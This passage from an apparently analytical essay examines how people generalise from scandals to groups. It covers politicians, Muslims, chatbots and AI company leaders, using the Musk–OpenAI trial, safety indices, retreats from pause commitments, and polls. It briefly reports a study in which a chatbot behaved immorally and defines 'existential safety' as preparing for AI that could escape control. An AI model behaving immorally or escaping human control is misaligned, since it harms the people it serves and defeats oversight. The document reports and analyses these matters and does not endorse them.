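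Bless and Schwarz explain this with their *inclusion/exclusion model*. To judge something, people form a mental picture of it and a standard to compare it with, and they make both out of whatever comes to mind. The culprits are politicians, so a student who has just thought of them includes them in the picture of "politicians in general", which then looks worse. Psychologists call this *assimilation*. The culprits can't be part of the picture of another individual politician, so they become part of the standard, and he looks better beside them, which is a *contrast* effect. The wider the category that people judge, the more likely they are to include a given case in it.

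The lower half of the table shows how much the order of the questions affects the ratings. Students seem to have based their second rating on their first. Those who had already rated the three politicians favourably then rated politicians in general at 5.5, compared with 4.1 among students without a reminder. A pollster could therefore report that the same scandal had raised or lowered trust in politicians, depending on which question came first.

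The model also makes predictions that this experiment did not test. Supporters of a party may regard its culprits as untypical, leave them out of their picture of the party, and so think better of it than before the scandal. Someone who already dislikes a politician may count him among the culprits as "another crook". The experiment gave no sign of this. One of the three named politicians had been in at least two scandals of his own, but the reminder affected his ratings no differently from the others'.

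On this account, politicians who separate themselves from a scandal can gain from it. An executive who quickly condemns a disgraced rival might gain in the same way, without giving anyone a reason to trust him.

With only eight students in each group, the effect sizes are very uncertain. The reported statistics imply that the reminder lowered trust in politicians in general by between almost nothing and about three points. The rise for the named politicians fell just short of statistical significance (p < 0.08). It may not have been a rise in trust, because students with the Barschel affair in mind might use the scale differently and give a higher number for the same level of trust. Bless and three colleagues later found both effects again with 125 students in *Reducing context effects by adding context information* (2000), so the original pattern is less likely to be an accident.

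### Reading about a new crime

Recalling an old scandal differs from reading about a new one. A German team ran four experiments with made-up newspaper reports about fictional male politicians, without mentioning their party. Some participants read that a politician had claimed expenses for private flights, or that the police suspected him of possessing child pornography. Others read something harmless or good about him, such as where he spent his holidays or how he got money for a school renovation.

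In three of the experiments, participants rated the politician himself. The reports of crime lowered his perceived integrity most, but also his perceived goodwill and competence. In the experiment on expenses fraud, his ratings fell by 1.86 standard deviations for integrity, 1.48 for goodwill and 0.88 for competence. One of the statements about competence was that the politician was well trained, and a false expenses claim is hardly evidence about his training. Psychologists call this spread of a bad impression a *halo effect*. People who conclude from a proven lie that an executive is also bad at engineering may be making the same mistake.

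The experiments also measured trust in others besides the culprit, on a scale from 0 to 5. The last column of the table shows how far that trust fell, in standard deviations (d).

| Participants | Rated the culprit first? | What they rated | After a harmless report | After a report of a crime | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 268 | No | Politicians in general | 2.38 | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| 268 | No | The political system | 3.31 | 2.74 | 0.52 |
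| 139 | Yes | Politicians in general | 2.15 | 1.87 | 0.25 |
| 122 | Yes | The political system | 2.78 | 2.59 | 0.23 |

The falls in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference between 0.74 and 0.25, since a gap that large would arise only about one time in 50 if the true effects were equal. But the two experiments differed in several ways. The 268 were students with an average age of 23, who read about a member of a state parliament. The 139 came from a broader sample with an average age of 48, and read about a member of the national parliament.

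The most interesting difference is that only the second group rated the culprit before rating politicians in general. Participants in the first group who wanted to condemn him may have marked down all politicians because they had no chance to mark down the man himself. This can't be the whole explanation, since every participant had first rated whether his behaviour was acceptable.

Another possible explanation is that people interpreted the questions as they would in ordinary conversation. Someone who has just given her opinion of one politician may reasonably assume that a question about politicians in general means the others. The experimenters encouraged this by saying that the next questions were not about a specific politician. If people did assume this, the larger fall partly reflected their opinion of the culprit, and the smaller fall is the better estimate of how much his crime damaged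 their opinion of other politicians. Similarly, a pollster who asks only about an industry's leaders just after one of them has been on trial may record anger at that one person.

The researchers also tested for contrast, which would mean that other politicians looked better beside the culprit. Each point less trust in the culprit went with 0.53 points less trust in politicians in general. The report lowered trust in the culprit by 1.51 points on average, which predicts a fall of 0.80 in trust in politicians. The actual fall was 0.28, and the researchers take the remaining 0.52 as a sign of contrast. But some people distrust everybody, and their answers would link the two ratings even if neither affected the other. The prediction of 0.80 would then be too high, and at least some of the apparent contrast would not be real.

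Politicians are such a large group that one more criminal should hardly change anyone's opinion of the rest, so the participants who had rated the culprit first were closer to the right answer.

### Blame for what others did

Blaming a group is different from generalising about it. A person can believe that members of a group are no more likely than anyone else to commit a crime and still hold all of them responsible when one does. *A Simple Intervention Reduces Anti-Muslim Sentiment*, from the American research institute ISPU, summarises five years of research in the United States and Europe. Non-Muslims blamed Muslims for attacks by individual extremists at nearly four times the rate at which they blamed white people for attacks by white supremacists.

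Bruneau, Kteily and Falk (2018), in *Interventions Highlighting Hypocrisy Reduce Collective Blame of Muslims*, found that people who blamed Muslims collectively also had more hostile attitudes to them. They warn that collective blame can license revenge on innocent people, as when hate crimes against Muslims increase after a terrorist attack. This can start a cycle of violence if the victims' group then blames the attackers' group.

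Better statistics won't necessarily stop people from blaming a whole group for some members' misconduct, because people can do this even when they know how common the misconduct is. An honest broker isn't responsible for another broker's forged records, whether 2% or 30% of brokers forge them. He might share responsibility if he knew about the forgery and kept quiet, but that would be because of his own conduct.

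### One AI system and all the others

In *The AI Double Standard*, Aikaterina Manoli, Janet Pauketat and Jacy Reese Anthis tested whether people judge all AI systems by the wrongdoing of one. In their first experiment, 720 people read about a chatbot or a human assistant. When the assistant behaved immorally, participants thought worse of it and of its whole group, either all chatbots or all human assistants. The effect on the group was about as strong for humans as for chatbots.

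The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the wrongdoer a name and described it simply as an AI or a human. The bad impression still spread to other AIs, but no longer to other humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people may see AIs as more alike than humans. The experimenters in Michigan found that people see students of another university as more alike, too. This would not always be a mistake with AIs, because two chatbots that run on the same underlying model may resemble each other very closely, and a fault in one is then good evidence of a fault in the other.

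These results concern AI systems, and neither experiment tested whether one AI executive's misconduct lowers trust in other executives. If anything, executives are more like the named humans in the second experiment, whose wrongdoing did not change how people judged others in their group.

### Teaching the law of large numbers

Most people understand something about sample size without being taught. Nisbett and colleagues point out that it sounds odd to ask for an explanation when someone's three grandchildren are all boys, but sensible when all nine are. Getting people to think this way is harder in subjects where chance is less obvious.

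Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tried to teach this in about 25 minutes. Their 347 participants were adults and high-school students from New Jersey. The full training began with a description of the law of large numbers, which is that a larger random sample tends to resemble its population more closely. The experimenter then drew samples of one, four and 25 gumballs from an urn in which 70% were blue, to show that larger samples tend to come closer to 70%. Finally, participants read three everyday problems with worked answers. Other participants got only part of this training, or none.

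All of them then answered questions about everyday situations, such as a traveller who distrusts an old man's advice about slot machines after playing them for a few minutes. People without training used statistical ideas in 42% of their answers, compared with 56% for people who had learned only the rule, 54% for people who had seen only the examples, and 64% for people who had had both. Among the answers that used statistical ideas, the share that used them well also rose, from 54% to 71%. Telling people about the law in only a sentence or two had almost no effect.

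Participants were least likely to think statistically about matters of personal judgement, such as whether a student would like a college. Across all groups, they did so in 33% of answers to such problems, compared with 75% for problems with an obvious element of chance, such as a lottery. Training helped about equally with every kind of problem, which is encouraging because judgements of character are mostly matters of personal judgement.

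The benefit can also extend outside the laboratory. Fong and colleagues telephoned 193 male students from a statistics course, half at the beginning of the term and half at the end, and pretended to be running a survey about sport. One question was why baseball's "Rookie of the Year" usually does worse in his second season. A good answer is that he won the award because his first season was exceptional, even for him. Of the students called at the beginning of the term, 16% gave a statistical explanation, compared with 37% of those called at the end. On a question about batting averages, the share was 50% at the beginning and 70% at the end, but on two other questions the course made no difference.

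The training has two weaknesses as a remedy for judging groups by their scandals. First, Fong and colleagues deliberately left out problems that almost nobody answers statistically, giving the experiments by Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett as an example. So their results don't show that training would have stopped people from judging welfare recipients by one untypical woman. Second, the law of large numbers applies to random samples. A student who has learned only to ask for more cases could be more impressed by a list of 50 crooked cardiologists than by a list of five, although a writer picked all 50 because they were crooked.

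Training can also make people too sceptical. On three of the questions, about 16% of trained participants dismissed a large sample as too small, compared with about 10% of untrained participants. Someone who has learned to distrust small samples might wrongly reject the regulator's audit of 100 randomly chosen brokers.

### Bringing other members to mind

The inclusion/exclusion model implies that a culprit has less influence on people who are also thinking of other members of the group. The experiment with 125 students tested this. *Reducing context effects by adding context information* reports that when the experimenters also brought other relevant politicians to mind, the untrustworthy politician did less to harm people's view of politicians in general and less to make other individual politicians look good.

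Anyone can try this without an experimenter. Someone who has just read about a crooked broker can list the other brokers they have dealt with and what they know about each. The list helps only if it doesn't come from the same source as the scandal. If the first five brokers they think of were all in the news for fraud, listing them will make the problem worse. Even a good list only reduces the influence of one vivid case, and it can't replace a base rate.

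### Asking the same question about one's own group

Bruneau and colleagues tried many ways of reducing collective blame, and most failed. The one that worked drew attention to an inconsistency by asking people how responsible their own group was for violence by its extremists, and then how responsible Muslims were for violence by theirs. Most people don't feel responsible for a stranger who shares their race or religion, and after saying so, they find it harder to blame an ordinary Muslim.

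An experimenter who tries many methods and keeps the best may have picked one that did best by chance. *A collective blame hypocrisy intervention enduringly reduces hostility towards Muslims* (Bruneau, Kteily and Urbiola, 2020) reports a stronger test, a preregistered study in Spain. It had more than 600 participants, according to Cosmos' *A better way to play the blame game*. Those who did the exercise blamed Muslims less and were less hostile to them than a control group, and the difference remained a month and a year later. A second study also found the benefits.

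The exercise takes about a minute. Center for Intercultural Dialogue's *1 Minute Intervention to Reduce Prejudice Through Logic* quotes Bruneau as describing "a fourfold difference from the control group". This ratio is hard to interpret because on a 100-point scale it could mean 40 versus 10 or 4 versus 1. Participants' policy views also changed, including their support for admitting Muslim refugees and for closing mosques.

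The exercise had more effect on people who value consistency, which supports the idea that it works by exposing a double standard. Bruneau thinks people are generally unaware of the inconsistency and that blaming Muslims less is an easy way to resolve it. But the exercise might have changed only what people were willing to say. *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, a review of research on political hostility, discusses the exercise in connection with *standing to blame*. People who realise they are in no position to judge tend to keep their criticism to themselves, and in a questionnaire this would look the same as a change of mind. The result after a year counts somewhat against this explanation, since embarrassment over a one-minute exercise should have faded by then. Reynolds, a writer for the British Psychological Society, doubts that such a short exercise can undo the social conditioning behind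 prejudice.

The question is easy to adapt to professions, though nobody in these studies judged one. A doctor might conclude from three scandals that insurance brokers are crooked. She can ask whether the list of cardiologists would lead her to the same conclusion about doctors. She would probably say no, because she knows hundreds of doctors and most of them are honest. She can then ask whether she knows brokers that well.

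Her answer about doctors might be wrong too, since people often excuse their own group. If a random audit found that 30% of the doctors in her city falsified records, she should accept the result, even if all the doctors she knows seem honest. The comparison can expose a double standard, but she needs evidence to tell which judgement is closer to the truth.

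## Test the claim that AI company leaders cannot be trusted

Most people know the leaders of AI companies only from the news, and in May 2026 much of that news came from one courtroom in Oakland, California.

### What the jury decided

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit and gave it money, but left after the other founders refused to give him more control. In his lawsuit he accused OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman and Altman's deputy Greg Brockman of betraying a shared plan to keep it a nonprofit that developed AI for the good of humanity. Altman replied that Musk was trying to weaken OpenAI to help his own AI company, xAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

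Musk wanted the court to remove Altman. The University of Sydney's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman* explains that he also wanted $130 billion from OpenAI, and argued that Microsoft, which had put billions into the company, owed a share for "aiding and abetting". His lawyers added that OpenAI's models already surpassed human intelligence in many tasks, and that the founding agreement did not allow OpenAI to license such AI commercially.

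Over three weeks, the lawyers showed the jury hundreds of pieces of evidence, including emails, diary entries and text messages. Some of it showed that OpenAI executives had worried in 2017 that Musk "could become a dictator". Several witnesses, including two former board members, said there had been concerns about Altman's truthfulness.

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued after the deadline set by the statute of limitations. Because the claim was too late, they did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed their mission. Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer, told Axios that the case had not settled its main question of how much freedom a nonprofit has to restructure after making commitments to its donors and the public. Musk said he would appeal.

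### What commentators concluded

Commentators went much further than the jury. Axios wrote that the trial had revealed a "sector" consumed by the power struggles and profit motives that its leaders had once warned about. In The Verge, a technology news site, Hayden Field's *Musk v. Altman proved that AI is led by the wrong people* (2026) refers to "a parade of untrustworthy executives". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute called the trial another example of "the corrupting influence of large piles of money".

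Other critics focused on how few people hold power over AI, which is easier to defend because it would be just as true if all of those people were honest. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the trial was a reminder of how much the future of AI depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures".

### Which leaders, how many, and compared with whom?

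"AI company leaders" here means the chief executives and controlling founders of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Others define the group differently. An August 2026 poll on AI leaders for the broadcaster CNBC included the heads of Nvidia, which makes chips, and Palantir, which supplies military targeting systems and has helped the US authorities find people for deportation. If someone distrusts "AI leaders" because of Palantir, that is not a judgment of the people who build ChatGPT or its rivals.

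The trial was about the leaders of OpenAI and xAI, two of the nine companies in the most recent comparison of leading developers. They are not a random sample, because they were in court after their leaders fell out, though two out of nine would be a reasonable number if chosen at random. Leaders who stay on good terms with their former partners, or settle disputes privately, don't have their old text messages read to a jury.

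The trial also lacked a comparison group, since no court has gone through the diaries and messages of the heads of nine banks or nine carmakers. Suppose such a search would turn up embarrassing messages about money and power for 90% of dishonest leaders, but also for 60% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and finding such messages raises a 10% chance of dishonesty only to about 14%. Testimony from former colleagues that a leader lied is much stronger evidence, but about that leader rather than the whole group.

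A lack of accusations counts in a leader's favour only if somebody was in a position to accuse. Nobody at the trial had any reason to ask for the private messages of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, so they would have stayed private whether he was honest or not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the trial should not change a reader's opinion of him.

### Promises to the White House

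A sample is the only practical way to find the rate of misconduct among 30,000 cardiologists, but anyone can look at each of nine companies. Looking at all nine avoids sampling error and the need to guess from one company what the others are like.

Outsiders can see what a company has published, which tests it reports and whether it has kept a public promise, but not what its chief executive told the board. Comparisons of all the companies are therefore mostly evidence about how the companies behave, and only indirectly about their leaders' honesty.

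In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test their models for dangers, report what their systems can and can't do, and protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items. The researchers looked for public proof from each company, dated up to the end of 2024, that it had done what each item required. Two of them separately scored all 480 company-item pairs and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

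On average, the companies could show that they had met 53% of the items. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and they averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

Some failings were widespread. Eleven of the 16 companies had published nothing that met any of the items on protecting model weights. No company met the item on helping citizens understand the technology and its limits.

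A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public proof that a company kept its promise, not that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Other parts of the scoring were generous. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated ones. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

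Anyone who inferred from the trial that OpenAI keeps its public promises less well than its rivals would have been wrong by this measure. That doesn't answer the witnesses who doubted Altman's truthfulness, because a company can publish plenty of safety documents while its chief executive misleads the board.

### Nine companies graded

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers the period since then. For the fourth edition, published in July 2026, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, and a panel of seven outside experts graded each company in six areas. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0. The table gives the overall scores, the grades in two of the areas, and Wang and colleagues' results for the companies that made commitments to the White House. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities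 and could escape control.

| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Governance and accountability | Existential safety | White House items met by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | D+ | 80% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | D+ | 83% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C- | D | 77% (Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F | 67% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | F | Made no commitment |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | Made no commitment |
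| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | Made no commitment |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | Made no commitment |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Made no commitment |

The companies differ widely. Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblower policy. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have not published a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

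They also share some failings. None scored above a D+ for existential safety. None had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model would help people cause serious harm, and almost none had let an independent body review its safety tests. Even Anthropic, with the highest score, got only a C+, and reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements".

The finding closest to the claim that leaders are dishonest comes from the Future of Life Institute. It reports that at three of nine companies, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders made reassuring public statements about safety that didn't match the company's commercial conduct or its position on legislation. Mistral has the lowest score, but its leaders openly play down the risks of advanced AI. They may be badly wrong, but their company's neglect of those risks is consistent with what they say.

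The institute is not neutral. Aguirre, who runs it, condemned the industry after the trial, and one of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The seven graders were independent of the institute, but each could decide how to weight the indicators, and their individual grades are confidential.

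The grades also depend on what companies disclose, and only five of the nine answered the institute's questionnaire. A company with good practices that publishes nothing would look much like one with no practices. This may particularly affect the Chinese companies, which work under state regulation and have less reason to publish voluntary commitments. The index and the White House study rank the four companies they both cover in almost the same order, but both rely heavily on the companies' own documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

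The ranking has also changed quickly. In the December 2025 edition, which Fortune (2025) reported, xAI came fourth and Meta sixth. Seven months later Meta was fourth and xAI seventh. It is hard to explain why the two companies moved in opposite directions by something that all the companies' leaders have in common.

### The promises to pause

The most damaging finding about the leading companies as a group is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Axios reported this under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These are four of the five companies in the index that have published a safety framework.

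Anthropic's change is the best documented. In September 2023 it became the first company to publish such a framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this with a version that doesn't contain the commitment, and it had issued three more versions by the end of May, according to Anthropic's list.

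Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. It had hoped that its tests would show clearly when a model had become dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous. Governments had acted more slowly than it expected. One company might also be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place alone. According to Semafor, an executive told the magazine TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

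In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund say that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, but no longer promises stronger protection against theft by hostile states. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. They say that Anthropic nevertheless gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct it.

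They disliked the change at first but came to prefer it. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the footnote, it would have had an incentive to argue that each new model added little risk, even when that was false. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow.

The other three companies made similar changes. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid too.

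Some observers generalised from Anthropic before they had looked at the other companies. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some people concluded from Anthropic's decision that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. There is a better argument for this conclusion than simply generalising from one member to the group. If the company that had done most to promote such commitments couldn't keep its own, companies that cared less about them would presumably do no better. This inference is sound if Anthropic was the most committed and the others were under the same pressure. But nobody needs to rely on it, since anyone can read the other companies' frameworks.

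### The case for judging them together

The belief that these leaders are alike is based on more than one trial. The best argument for it is that the leaders share several causes of bad conduct.

One is the race between the companies. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone unless regulators act. Companies in a race also tend to change policies in the same direction at about the same time, as these have. Besides weakening their promises to pause, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use of their models between 2024 and 2026.

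Money is another. When the trial ended, OpenAI was worth $852 billion, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI, were all planning to sell shares to the public. Investors who have paid that much for a company expect it to grow, and a pause would cost all three companies a lot of money.

Outsiders also have few ways to check on them. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its own safety advisory group. It is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop its executives from releasing a model. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework". In the experiments that Barends and colleagues reviewed, monitoring reduced misconduct more than any other measure, so its absence should worry people whatever they think of the individual leaders.

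Shared origins are the weakest part of the case. Seven former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic, and Musk helped to found OpenAI before he started xAI, so three of the nine companies go back to one small circle of people. The other six did not come out of OpenAI. The three related companies may have attracted the same kind of person, but people who leave an organisation to compete with it may have left because they were different, as Liggett was when it broke with the other cigarette makers.

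Together, these arguments are good grounds to expect the leading companies to give up burdensome promises when their rivals don't make the same ones. Anyone who planned to rely on a promise to pause should no longer do so, whichever of the four companies made it and whatever the reason for the change.

They give much weaker grounds for calling the leaders dishonest. If the pressure is so strong that almost any chief executive would have dropped the promise, then honest and dishonest leaders were almost equally likely to drop it, so we learn little about these leaders' honesty from the fact that they did. Field's headline says that the wrong people lead AI, but the argument from pressure implies that different people in the same jobs would have done much the same. A critic can hold that both are partly true, but the more the pressure explains the leaders' conduct, the less reason there is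 to attribute it to bad character.

Pressure doesn't fully explain what leaders do, because they can respond to it in different ways. A leader can abandon a promise openly and give the reasons, abandon it quietly, or keep announcing it while ignoring it. Only the last is plainly a lie, though leaders also aren't being candid when they let people believe a promise is firmer than its footnotes show.

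How the leaders respond to the pressure also matters. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Hassabis has said that he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these statements depend on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms, and no company has offered to go first. The statements are poor evidence of whether the leaders are sincere, because a sincere leader who couldn't stop alone would make them, and so would an insincere one who wanted credit for caution and knew that the conditions were unlikely to be met.

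Lobbying is better evidence because companies must commit resources to it. A leader who believes that only rules for everyone can solve the problem should want those rules. The reviewers found that Anthropic generally engaged positively with proposed legislation, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were more hostile. Williams and Freund think that even Anthropic does less to promote regulation than its own reasoning requires. The companies again differ, although they all face the same pressure.

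### One guilty leader and the other eight

The correlation between members is still useful for judging conduct that outsiders can't observe, such as what a leader tells the board in private. Suppose that 10% of chief executives mislead their boards, and that the trial had proved that one of the nine leaders did. The correlation, r, then determines how likely it is that each of the other eight did too.

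A low value would be 0.05, a little more than half of the 0.09 estimated for colleagues who share a workplace climate. A high value would be 0.5, about twice what American car buyers seem to have assumed when they turned against BMW and Mercedes-Benz. The last two rows of the table again treat r as a record of earlier cases.

| If one leader is guilty | r = 0.05 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that any other particular leader is guilty | 15% | 55% |
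| Expected number of guilty leaders among the other eight | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| Chance that most of the nine are guilty | 4% | 62% |
| Chance that all nine are guilty | about 1 in 57,000 | 14% |

The claim that all AI company leaders mislead their boards is probably false even if the correlation is high, and the claim that most of them do is probably false if it is low. The table also overstates the case against these leaders, because the formula assumes that the guilty leader came to our attention by chance.

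The most plausible correlation depends on the conduct. It must be high for weakening a promise to pause, because the race gives every company the same reason to do it. But people can read the companies' published policies instead of inferring this from a formula. Whether a leader misleads the board depends more on the leader and on how closely that board asks questions. No one has shown that the nine leaders coordinated on this or learned it from one another, so a correlation near the bottom of the range is more reasonable.

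The result also depends on the base rate. Someone who already believed that half of all chief executives mislead their boards would, with the low correlation, put the chance for each of the other eight at 52.5%. The proven case would add only 2.5 points, so nearly all of this person's distrust of AI leaders would come from a distrust of chief executives in general.

### What the polls measure

Many people don't trust these leaders. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reports that 33% of American adults in a November 2026 Pew Research Center survey had confidence in tech leaders to act in the public's best interests, a lower share than for the other groups in the survey. The survey provides the comparison with other groups that the trial lacked, but it compares people's opinions of the groups, not how the groups behave. "Tech leaders" also includes more people than the heads of AI companies.

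For the CNBC poll, Generation Lab gave more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 the names of nine executives and asked, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" The percentages come from TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026), which gives no figure for Jensen Huang of Nvidia but places him between Zuckerberg and Pichai.

| Executive | Company | Trust | Company's score in the AI Safety Index |
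|---|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% | Not graded |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% | 2.28 |
| Elon Musk | xAI | 30% | 0.65 |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% | 1.32 |
| Jensen Huang | Nvidia | 26–29% | Not graded |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% | 2.01 (Google DeepMind) |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% | 2.66 |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% | Not graded |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% | Not graded |

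With about 1,000 respondents, each figure could be off by about three points, so the differences between Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg are too small to rank them. The ratings don't follow the companies' safety records. Amodei has the lowest rating of the five executives whose companies the index covers, although his company has the highest score. Musk's company has the lowest score of those five. Altman came second in the ratings three months after witnesses questioned his truthfulness in court.

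Respondents may have given such different people such similar ratings because they judged the category instead of the person. Young Americans distrust other powerful people and institutions too. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 20% of adults under 30 trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 30% a year earlier. Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that when people aged 18 to 34 were asked which political party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, the most common answer was neither, at 36%. Someone with this general distrust may say "don't trust" to every name on a list.

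Many respondents may also not have known who the executives were. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) includes polling from March and April 2026 in which Morning Consult asked American adults whether they trusted each company to do the right thing. The share who didn't know or had no opinion was 73% for Anthropic, 80% for xAI and 44% for OpenAI. These figures are for companies and for adults of all ages, but it is unlikely that many more people have a considered view of Amodei than of the company he runs.

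The answer options probably affected the results as well. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that 69% said they didn't trust Altman, 70% Musk, 71% Zuckerberg, 79% Thiel and 81% Karp. For each of them, the shares who did and didn't trust him add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that respondents could not answer "don't know". When the same pollster offered "not sure" in a survey about possible presidential candidates, between 20% and 79% chose it, depending on the politician (The Generation Lab, 2026).

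Without that option, a person who has never heard of an executive will reasonably choose "don't trust", because they have no reason to trust a stranger with something important. Amodei's 24% is therefore compatible with very different levels of trust among the people who knew of him. Suppose that 60% of the respondents had never heard of him. If all of them chose "don't trust", his 24% came entirely from the 40% who knew of him, so 60% of that group trusted him. If a quarter of the people who had never heard of him chose "trust" anyway, only about 22% of those who knew of him trusted him.

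The wording of a poll can change its results a lot. In Morning Consult's own survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May, during the trial, people could agree with any of a list of statements about American AI companies. Only 12% agreed that the leaders "are generally credible and trustworthy", but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run these companies, and at least 60% agreed with neither statement. Critics would therefore be wrong to quote the 12% as proof of near-universal distrust. In the CNBC poll, at least 65% said they didn't trust each executive, although that poll was of younger people.

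People distinguish between companies they know. In the year to April 2026, Americans' net trust (the share who trust minus the share who distrust) rose six points for Google's Gemini and fell 5.5 points for xAI. Even in the CNBC poll, Nadella was 16 points ahead of Karp, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

Opinions also depend on who is asked. On the same measure, ChatGPT scored 18 in the United States, 73 in India and 80 in Nigeria, although its maker and chief executive are the same in all three. The ranking of groups also changes with the question. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies did badly, but better than large tech companies, news organisations or the federal government.

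A question about the whole group is even harder to interpret. In *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), YouGov asked Americans on 13 November 2026 about the leaders of "major AI companies", without naming any. Respondents had to decide who the leaders were. Those who thought of Altman and Musk in court may have rated the whole group lower, as the Mannheim students did with politicians after recalling a scandal, but might have rated another leader higher if asked about him by name.

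The polls are good evidence that most Americans don't place their trust in these leaders, but poor evidence that most have judged them dishonest. A pollster could separate the explanations by offering a random half of the respondents a "don't know" option and asking everyone which company each executive runs.

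## Assess the motives of one AI company leader

The young Americans who rated Amodei below Musk may have had no particular reason for it. Anyone who wants a considered opinion of a leader has to look at that leader's own record, and will soon have to consider motive. Critics of AI companies often object less to what a leader has done than to the greed or ambition they suspect behind it. We can't observe motives, so we have to infer them from what the person says and does.

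### When conduct reveals a motive

Conduct is evidence of a motive only if someone with a different motive would probably have acted differently. Suppose a broker overcharges a client and then refunds the money. If he pays the day after the regulator writes to him, the client learns almost nothing about his honesty, because a crook would have paid too (a likelihood ratio of about 1). If he pays before anyone has noticed the mistake, the refund is good evidence of honesty, because a crook would probably have kept quiet (a likelihood ratio well above 1).

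People often skip this test because conduct that fits a motive feels like proof of it. A critic who is sure that a chief executive cares only about money may blame greed whether she raises prices or lowers them. In that case, neither decision is evidence of greed.

In 1967 the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed three questions for deciding whether a person's behavior comes from their character or their situation. Suppose a broker called Anna shouts at a client called Tom.

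- Do others in the same position act this way? If every broker who deals with Tom ends up shouting, the cause is probably Tom.
- Does this person act this way elsewhere? If Anna also shouts at other clients and at waiters, the cause is probably Anna.
- Does it happen every time? If she has shouted at Tom once in ten years, she may have had a bad day.

A person's conduct points to their character when they repeat it in different settings and few other people behave that way. It points to the situation when nearly everyone in the same position does the same thing. People tend to neglect how others behave, as they did when they judged the man who failed to help someone having a seizure.

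Four companies in the same race all retreated from promises to pause, so by Kelley's first question, the retreat tells us little about any one leader. But the leaders would also have acted alike if the job attracted only reckless people. Kelley's second question can help tell these explanations apart, because someone who was reckless before taking the job did not become reckless because of it.

Kelley also described how people explain an action that has several possible causes. They give a cause less weight when another would have been enough by itself, and more weight when the person had to give something up to act. For example, a donation is weak evidence of generosity if it wins the donor a contract, but strong evidence if it loses him one.

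### Why do the leaders warn about their own product?

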